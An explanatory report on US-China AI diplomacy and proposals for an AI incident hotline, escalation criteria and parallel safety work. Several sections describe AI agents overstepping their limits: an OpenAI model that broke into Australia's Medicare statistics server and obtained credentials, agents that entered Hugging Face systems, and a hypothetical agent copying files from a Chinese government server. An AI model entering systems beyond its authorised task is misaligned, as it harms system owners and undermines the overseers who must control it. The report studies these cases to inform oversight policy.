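# US-China cooperation on AI and technology: crisis channels, mutual restraint and the race to the bottom

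## What a floor under US-China technology rivalry means, and what has been agreed

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and their companies train most of the world's frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time). Each government treats a lead in AI, and in the chips it runs on, as a source of economic and military strength. The US government limits sales of advanced chips to China, and China has restricted exports of rare earths, metals that much of modern industry needs, in response to American tariffs.

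While competing, the two governments have begun to discuss shared dangers, such as a model that breaks into computers its makers never meant it to touch, or a weapon that acts before any person has decided. The results so far are thin, and none is a treaty. Between November 2024 and November 2026 the leaders agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI and promised a line for warnings about AI incidents. According to the American treasury secretary, they also reached an understanding about military decisions.

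### The terms

American officials began to speak of building a *floor* under the relationship in 2022, before President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Bali. They meant a minimum of contact and restraint that would keep the competition from turning into crisis or war. China had cut some of that contact in August 2022, when it broke off several military dialogues in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore part of it by resuming military talks.

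A *guardrail* is a specific rule, practice or channel that keeps competition within limits, such as a requirement that only a human may decide to use a nuclear weapon.

A *confidence-building measure* uses notice or information to reduce the chance that rivals misread each other, without limiting what either side may build. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Neither side gave up any missiles, but each had less reason to mistake a launch on its radar for an attack.

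A *mutual limit* is a commitment by both sides not to build, train or use something beyond an agreed line. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Such a limit raises the problem of *verification*, or how each side checks that the other is keeping its commitment, so New START let inspectors from each country visit the other's missile bases.

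In a *race to the bottom*, each competitor cuts safety because it fears losing to a rival that does. All of them can end up taking a risk that none would have chosen alone.

A floor does not necessarily stop a race to the bottom. A hotline may keep an accident from turning into a war while developers in both countries cut corners as before. Much of the disagreement about what Washington and Beijing should do together arises because some writers are thinking of accidental war and others of developers cutting corners.

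### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after a single round of government talks on AI in Geneva had produced no agreement. The White House said the two leaders had affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and wanted both countries to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's official account included the same point about nuclear weapons. The two countries had not made such a statement together before.

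The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the work that comes before it, such as reading satellite data, judging whether an attack is under way and drawing up options. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system mistook other signals for incoming missiles would still have complied with it. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised human control over actions critical to both informing and carrying out a nuclear decision.

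The leaders also did not define "human control" or provide any way to check it, and there was no sign that either country had planned to hand the decision to a machine. The statement put both governments on record, in nearly the same words, as ruling out one use of AI. It remains the only commitment on military AI that both have clearly published.

### Beijing, May 2026

The next step came eighteen months later, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. The summit produced a new name for the whole relationship, "constructive strategic stability". One contribution to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) traces the phrase to "strategic stability", a term the American government had taken up in February.

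In the Cold War, "strategic stability" referred fairly precisely to a state in which neither side gains by striking first. Chinese diplomats in 2026 use the phrase for the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, argues that the two governments define it differently and that the Trump-Xi summit produced "a mutually useful ambiguity". The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* says the American use of the concept indicated that the Trump administration was adopting Xi's framing.

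AI received less attention. On 19 May, a few days after the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments. His remarks, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), included no date, agenda or names. Guo said the two countries, as the leading AI powers, needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance.

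In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported on former US officials who supported the talks for what Washington could learn about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese spokesman, by contrast, spoke of shared leadership. Both sides can want the talks for these reasons, though they may want different things from them.

The two governments' accounts of the summit differed clearly on trade, according to a comparison by The Asia Group. Chinese officials wrote that a new trade council would discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on particular products, while the White House avoided direct references to tariffs. Each government was describing the same bargain to its own public, and both did the same with the autumn's AI agreements.

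### New York and Washington, September 2026

The AI dialogue began as part of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' economic negotiations, met in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two sides had agreed to keep talking about AI safety and had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

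The round ended on 23 September with further agreements on AI, which a senior official of China's commerce ministry set out in a text republished as Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). According to the official, He Lifeng and Bessent had established an AI dialogue under their joint leadership and had already held its first session, on risks and benefits. They would hold another before the end of November. The two sides had also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. AI is seventh of the ten items on the ministry's list, between financial services and the extension of the tariff truce.

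The ministry's spokesman, whom Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes, also placed the dialogue under the trade mechanism. This arrangement is odd but has advantages. Bessent and He have their presidents' attention, and their teams had met for eight rounds since the previous year, so they are used to working together in a way that a new body of AI experts would not be. However, neither man commands armed forces or supervises AI laboratories, and neither government has announced where the AI dialogue would continue if the trade talks broke down.

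Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The outcome on AI was unclear until the last hours. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. Late that night, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own version the next day.

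ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) places the American and Chinese passages side by side, and they are nearly translations of each other. In both, the governments establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The two differences are that the American text has the next exchange occurring "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026", and uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI".

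"Super intelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration has used it since September 2026 to mean all AI. An "SI incident" in the American text could therefore involve an ordinary system. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had also agreed to use the new name for AI. The Chinese government did not use it in its own text that weekend, and neither did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The name is a minor matter, but the White House announced a joint decision that China's published text does not confirm, and a more important case of this kind followed two months later.

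The September texts commit the governments to talk and to build a channel, but they do not commit anyone to report anything. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese officials were warmer, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

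The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as "an effort to make that stability more durable and institutionalized". According to the article, the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

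### Two agendas for November

A person on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the September negotiators had run short of time and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account's article, which also appeared on Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists what its writers thought the next round could settle.

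They wanted the two sides to define a "major risk" and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They also wanted rules for the incident channel that set out which events a government must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. Finally, they wanted a wider forum for the talks, where China would participate fully and more countries could be heard.

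Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also spoke of a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and said the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

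Both lists include the channel, but they have little else in common. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention pre-release testing or human authority over consequential decisions. The Chinese commentators asked for some kind of penalty to enforce the duty to report, which Bessent did not offer. They also hoped to bring in more countries, but in Shenzhen on 19 November Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

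It is unclear whether the November round took place as a formal session. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had still not announced a separate date for it. A week later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round as set for November. The deadline in the commerce ministry's version passed on 30 November, and no report of a session has come to light.

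Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. The first session became public within about a day of the September trade talks, so the longer silence this time is weak evidence of a delay or of something less than a full round.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

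Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting on 19 November on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips.

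The news about AI came the next day, when Bessent told the business channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and said later in the interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations come from a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

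These formulas differ. "Any military decisions" would cover a single drone firing on a patrol boat, but "major military operation" probably would not, and Bessent did not explain what makes an operation major. Involvement is also a weaker requirement than the "control" in the Lima statement, because an officer who approves a machine-generated target list in a few seconds is still involved. But the Shenzhen understanding, if it holds, extends well beyond nuclear weapons to conventional war, where armed forces already use AI and would have to give something up to keep a promise.

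The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include it. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is Xi's recommendation about AI in general, not something the two leaders agreed. The joint decision that Xinhua does report is to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

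Bessent's version is still believable, because Xi's wording is compatible with it and China had accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons two years before. But Xi's wording does not confirm the military understanding, and it is not established that Beijing has confirmed it anywhere else in its own words. For now the understanding rests on the oral account of an American economic official. Bessent said that competition would not affect it, and in the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

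### What the governments have not made public

Specialists use *crisis channel* to mean an agreed line of communication, such as a hotline, with named contacts and procedures for use when something goes wrong. By that standard, the AI incident channel was still a plan in mid-November. EconoTimes found nothing in the public materials on who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz had made a similar complaint about triggers and notifications on the day of the September announcement.

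The threshold seems to have changed more than once. According to Lim and Kok's report on the New York talks, the proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. The texts of 26 September set no threshold. By November, Bessent was speaking of a "serious incident" involving a government's own SI models.

A case from June 2026 shows why the wording matters. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached anyone's individual records. In common usage, an *AI incident* is a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour endangers people or property, and people could argue at length over whether this case qualifies.

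Washington would presumably not have had to call Beijing under a national security test, but it might have had to under the September wording. A call would also have depended on the company promptly telling its own government, and neither government has said how a laboratory's knowledge would reach the official responsible for making the call. If the model had been open-weight, meaning that anyone could download, run and alter it, it would have been hard even to say whose model it was.

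The most serious gap may be the lack of a rule for what happens after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries share neither criteria for giving notice nor an understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even those. EconoTimes reports both views.

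### Five positions, and what divides them

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. There are five main views of what the two governments should try to do at that meeting and afterwards.

- Build crisis channels first, because an accident could come before any larger bargain and a working line asks neither side to slow down.
- Let each country reduce AI risk for its own reasons and compare notes with the other. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this "AI safety in parallel".
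- Negotiate mutual limits with verification, since talk alone leaves the race as fast as it was.
- Protect the American lead first, and cooperate only where that costs none of it.
- Settle on terms of equality. Many Chinese officials and scholars ask for this, and hold that a country cannot restrict its partner's technology and expect its trust on safety.

People who hold these views disagree about values, but much of their disagreement is about facts. If rivalry does not make developers less careful, the case for limits is much less urgent. If officials leave hotlines unanswered in a crisis, a new one for AI is worth less than its supporters hope. The record of past rivals is evidence about whether the United States and China could keep a limit that each would be tempted to break. Advocates of an American lead and advocates of equality also disagree about whether export controls and threats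 to supplies bring the other side to negotiate or keep it away.

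## The case for crisis channels first

People who want crisis channels first worry most that one country will mistake an AI accident in the other for an attack. If an AI system in one country goes wrong and does damage in the other, officials there might have a few hours to decide whether they are under attack. They are less likely to retaliate if the first government can quickly explain what happened and they have some reason to believe it.

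*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) gives two examples of when a hotline would be needed. In the first, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants the Chinese military to know that the drone's actions are unintended. In the second, Chinese officials learn that a very capable AI model from a laboratory in a third country has begun amassing resources on the world's stock markets and trying to access critical infrastructure. In that case, the two governments might have only minutes to act together.

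The US and China would each give up very little by setting up a crisis channel. Neither would have to slow down research, admit inspectors or surrender a weapon, and they would not have to resolve their dispute over chips. Washington kept export controls out of the alert system it proposed in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The argument for setting up crisis channels first is that officials cannot improvise one in the middle of a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow their messages were. The Soviet ambassador later recalled, in a passage Ruhl quotes, that his embassy gave its cables to a messenger and could only pray that he went straight to the telegraph office. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from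 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, adds that international rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew out of narrow, practical measures. That is encouraging, though it does not show that the narrow measures caused the broader ones.

The two countries already have a hotline between their capitals and a telephone link between their defence ministries. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, argue that neither suits AI. The defence link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. The people who answer lack the expertise to interpret a technical description, and the two sides have no agreed terms to use instead. Both lines have also gone unused or unanswered in earlier crises.

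### The dialogue that IAPS proposes

Elmgren and Koh work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that has produced the most detailed designs. They published provisional recommendations after the Beijing summit in May 2026. In September, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed a standing body with four functions:

- to agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
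- to exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- to set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident;
- to consult after an incident and review what happened.

Only the third is a crisis channel in the strict sense, but the first has to come before it because an alert means little to a recipient who uses its terms differently. An essay from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also recommends starting with shared categories and suggests the three in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks.

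The third of those categories would already cause some difficulty, because Elmgren and Koh count an event as an AI incident only if it requires "an urgent large-scale response". This definition is narrower than common usage and leaves out anything that develops slowly, as systemic risks usually do.

Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group led by appointed representatives, with subgroups, to be set up in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, people from AI companies, and military and civilian cybersecurity specialists. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue from past dialogues that such arrangements last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments benefit.

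The notification line would be voluntary and carry only factual, technical information. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because they think "reporting" sounds like regulation. They want officials to use the line in quiet times too, so that it still works in an emergency.

Elmgren and Koh propose a three-tier scheme for when officials would use the line and how it would operate in each case. The scheme builds on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, draws between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The Forum's slides for a May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated government body about a qualifying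 event. Incident response, in ordinary usage, means containing the damage. Officials who confuse the three may mistake a routine bulletin for an emergency, or the reverse.

Elmgren and Koh want the line to deal only with dangers that both governments share, such as criminals misusing a model or a system escaping its developer's control. They exclude attacks clearly attributed to a state. If American officials used the line to accuse a Chinese agency of hacking, Chinese officials would have to deny the charge and would have less reason to trust the next message. Such accusations would go through other diplomatic or intelligence contacts.

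They also expect Americans to worry that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part. They answer that neither government will use the crisis channel as leverage if both are about equally afraid of what it guards against. They see signs of this fear in a 2025 Chinese emergency plan that puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and in the Trump administration's turn towards oversight after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a powerful model. These signs show that each government worries about AI, but not that each would value a call from the other.

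### Who would pick up

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it knows how to run this kind of line. CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers and is the government's first point of contact with them. According to *AI Incident Response* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the administration's AI Action Plan also tasks CAISI and its parent agency with adding AI to the standards and toolkits of incident response teams.

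The Chinese foreign ministry would be the State Department's natural counterpart, but it lacks technical knowledge. Elmgren and Koh would therefore pair it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that assesses AI models before release and is close to the political leadership. They also consider giving the regulator the lead, so that a notice would go directly to people who understand it.

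Some advocates of crisis channels prefer civilian hosts because governments tend to cut military contacts first to show displeasure, as China did in August 2022. A civilian line could also carry technical details without routing them through political leaders.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) reports that in both capitals, expertise in testing models and political authority often belong to different people. No choice of host solves this problem. At least nine American bodies have some part in governing frontier AI, and none is clearly in charge of the diplomacy.

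The September agreement put the dialogue under Bessent and He Lifeng, who have authority but no technical staff of this sort. The IAPS pairing would have the expertise but lack the authority, and it is not obvious which weakness is worse. In an emergency, a specialist could tell Bessent what to say faster than CAISI could gain his standing in Beijing, but only if someone had arranged beforehand which specialist to call.

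### Military systems

Ruhl would treat civilian and military AI incidents alike, with either a dedicated line for both or an explicit agreement to discuss them on the existing lines. His model is the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. He suggests that an AI version could include notice of major training runs and new military systems that use AI.

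Giving notice of large training runs would reveal more than using the IAPS line, because a rival would learn something about a company's plans even when nothing had gone wrong. Governments that would accept a call about accidents might therefore refuse this part.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American specialists in military technology, have proposed a separate incidents agreement for autonomous weapons. Ruhl describes a similar suggestion by the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other, including a ban on simulated attacks.

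An agreement of this kind applies before a hotline is needed. A captain who comes too close can radio an explanation, but an uncrewed boat may have nobody in contact who can give one. Rules about distance, signals and manoeuvres would help the other side judge whether the boat was behaving normally. The idea has some support in China. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, has cited confidence-building measures like the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the rivalry.

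The IAPS design is weakest on military AI in the physical world, including drones, which Godek and Elmgren would leave to adapted versions of the existing defence channels. Elmgren and Koh consider the existing channels slow and exposed to politics. Keeping the armed forces at a distance may help the civilian line survive, but a stray drone near a warship is probably more likely to lead to shooting than a stray program in a database. An incidents agreement for autonomous systems would fill part of this gap.

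### When to send an alert

If the threshold for reporting incidents is very high, officials learn of accidents from the news, and if they receive alerts about everything, they stop reading them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident calls for an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents. An official works through the criteria in order, then escalates the incident if governments need to coordinate, issues an alert if sharing information or offering help is enough, or discards it.

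The official uses the first two criteria to filter out incidents where AI was not a cause and incidents that existing rules exclude, as many exclude military uses. The official then checks a short list of events that justify escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm: a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), and a developer losing control of its model.

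Gomez and Machado (2026) explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that these cases leave little time to intervene and that no single actor can see the whole path from cause to harm. World Health Organization rules similarly require countries to report smallpox whatever the number of cases.

For everything else, the official asks:

- whether the incident belongs to a pattern with a common cause;
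- what harm it has done, and how severe that is on a five-level scale;
- whether containing it takes more than one country;
- whether permanent damage in one country would spread to others;
- whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that others share.

Gomez and colleagues classified five of the ten incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They discarded an alleged ricin plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI played any part, and the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets because military uses were out of scope. In the third discarded case, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly failed to alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because AI could have given warning of the attack but had not caused it.

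The ricin case is the most troubling for a crisis channel. AI help with a biological or chemical weapon is one of the three grounds for immediate escalation, but an official who waits for proof of AI's role may never escalate. A provisional alert, marked as uncertain, would be safer.

The criteria also worked poorly for harm that accumulates. At the peak, users of the image generator Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. OpenAI has reported that some 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Single cases fell below the threshold, and Gomez and colleagues escalated both incidents only after grouping many cases. They also report that neither incident reached level four, the level for escalation, in any one category when they applied the scale's quantified descriptions, so the decision to escalate evidently involved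 some judgement.

The definitions in existing laws would miss more incidents. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, stolen weights count as a critical incident only if the theft results in death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also requires actual harm in most cases, and some of its tests, such as whether obligations protecting fundamental rights were infringed, are hard for an engineer to apply quickly. "Serious incident", the phrase Bessent used in November, would also be hard to apply without a list of examples. EU rules for failures in banks' computer systems set usable numerical thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

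Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often such criteria fail, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. Even so, a strict reading of Elmgren and Koh's definition would keep all five escalated incidents off the IAPS line. Three had links to states: a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude for espionage, and two Russian influence campaigns. The other two were the slow harms. A line that narrow would go unused most of the time, and its operators would get their practice almost entirely from routine exchanges and drills.

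### An American agent in a Chinese database

Suppose an American company is training an agent and asks it to find out what a Chinese province spends on a certain medicine. The agent cannot find the published figures. It discovers a flaw in the province's health statistics server, runs commands there and copies internal files, which nobody at the company intended.

The company's monitoring flags the commands, and engineers stop the run and save the logs. The company then calls CAISI, which works through the criteria. AI was plainly the cause, and nothing military is involved. Whether the developer has "lost control" is arguable, since the agent exceeded its task but stopped when engineers ended the run. If CAISI decides that the developer did lose control, it escalates. Otherwise, the incident still qualifies for an alert as a near miss, because the same behaviour could recur in other models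 and other countries.

Under Elmgren and Koh's definition the answer might be different, because a few copied files hardly call for an urgent, large-scale response. The two governments would then have to treat the matter as routine information sharing, or agree beforehand that unauthorised entry into a government system always counts. The second option seems wiser, because the way the break-in looks to the other side matters most and depends little on the damage.

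The State Department then sends a first notice to the Chinese foreign ministry, with a copy to the cyberspace regulator. A useful notice would state when the agent entered the server, the server's address, the commands the agent ran, the files it copied and when the company stopped it. It would also name a technical contact and mark whatever is still uncertain, but leave out how the company built the model.

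Chinese specialists compare the notice with the server's logs, close the security hole and send questions back. Some weeks later the two sides review the case and change the threshold if it was unclear.

Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since an intelligence service caught breaking into a server might also call it an accident. A notice would be more credible if it included details that Chinese specialists could check against their own logs, and if it arrived before the victim had found the intrusion.

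If Chinese defenders found the intrusion first, they would see an American company's system inside a government server and might well attribute the intrusion to the American state. The IAPS rule would then exclude the matter from the line, even though a call should help settle whether the American state was behind it. The rule would have to allow a call for as long as attribution remains in doubt.

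### The Medicare breach

The Medicare case of June 2026 closely resembled this example. OpenAI had asked its model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct how the news spread. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time.

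| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian agency | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 September to about 19 September | 9 |

A crisis channel between governments could have shortened only the last nine days of a delay of about ninety-two. OpenAI does not seem to have known about the breach for most of the time before that. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) and Information Age report that OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of earlier runs, after its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

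For the next four weeks, the company did not tell the Australian government what it knew. It then wrote, at 2.42am, to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

The first notice also seems to have been wrong on one point. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By October, EconoTimes reported, OpenAI was saying that the model had used its access to obtain credentials. Early accounts of computer break-ins often need correcting, and an ally can tolerate that. Washington or Beijing could take such a correction from the other as a sign that the first account was a cover story.

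Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a public inbox. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such events. It also named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

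Anthropic has had cases similar to OpenAI's. EconoTimes notes that it has disclosed four in which Claude reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests because someone had mistakenly connected the test environments to the internet. Such accidents are common enough that one could plausibly reach a Chinese government server.

### What governments do not know, and what they would rather not say

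The Medicare timetable supports the most practical objection to a crisis channel, that a government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. Gomez and colleagues find that developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard early, and that they have the least reason to report it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. The Chinese duty covered illegal content, which is of little use to a crisis channel.

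Governments can require much faster reporting than OpenAI's. The review *AI Incident Reporting* describes draft Chinese rules from December 2023 that would have given operators one hour to report the more severe cybersecurity incidents. But a reporting deadline doesn't help during the weeks before a company notices a breach. To catch breaches sooner, developers have to monitor their agents while they run.

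Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that the governments should work on reporting and a crisis channel at the same time because a channel takes time to negotiate. This is reasonable, since starting early requires little. But until companies report promptly, the channel will mostly carry news of accidents that are already visible from outside.

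Wei and Heim, who studied nine industries including aviation and nuclear power, warn that a system that punishes those who report is poor at collecting lessons, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. They suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability. A company that expects its report to reach Beijing has another reason to keep quiet, so CAISI would probably have to promise control over what it passes on. The Chinese commentators who want consequences for a government that fails to report favour a duty that the IAPS design deliberately avoids.

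A second objection is that reports expose weaknesses, because a rival can learn something from any notice about what a model can do and how closely its developer monitors it. In the database example, this risk is tolerable because the most useful information in the notice is about a security flaw in the recipient's own server.

Stolen weights are a harder case. If Washington told Beijing that criminals had taken a frontier model, Chinese agencies might help contain it, or they might look for a copy. American agencies would face the same temptation if the theft happened in China. Because notification is voluntary, either government could keep quiet, and would be most inclined to do so about the thefts that Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately.

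## The case for parallel safety work without bargaining

A crisis channel is used only after something has gone wrong. Matt Sheehan's proposal, AI safety in parallel, is meant to make accidents rarer. Each country would test and restrain its own models whatever the other did, and specialists from both would meet regularly to compare methods.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects two benefits from parallel safety work. Good methods would spread, so fewer disasters would start in one country and reach the other. Each government would also know more about the other's safety work and have less reason to assume the worst. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus, because one with real force is probably out of reach for now.

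Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action and suggest a format for the talks. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) give more detail on what specialists could discuss. Their essay appeared in *Foreign Affairs* a month before the Beijing summit.

Americans have a selfish reason to want safer Chinese models, since a criminal anywhere can download most of them. Knight and Singer cite US government research which found that R1-0528, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. When researchers used standard tricks to get around safety controls, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time, while comparable American models did so 8 percent of the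 time. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the gap may have changed.

### Why not bargain

Sheehan's main argument against bargaining is that safety work done as a concession will be done badly. The dangers change with every generation of models, and a government will keep up with them only if it continues to want to solve the problem. A government that tested its models only to obtain better chips would have little reason to do more than the minimum. If looser export controls are all that Chinese officials want from the talks, Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away.

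MacCarthy and Schonander point to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model. In their account, neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. This is a fair reading of what happened in Lima, but it also shows that the method alone can only record restraint both sides have already chosen, without giving either a reason to accept a restraint it dislikes.

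Knight and Singer's example from gene editing is more encouraging. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, and scientists around the world condemned him. China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. Beijing changed its rules without a treaty or an American concession. However, it probably gave up much less than it would by holding back a frontier model.

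Some specialists want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should aim for agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for agreed red lines on issues like cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both goals too ambitious for the next phase, though they would allow red lines later, once some trust exists.

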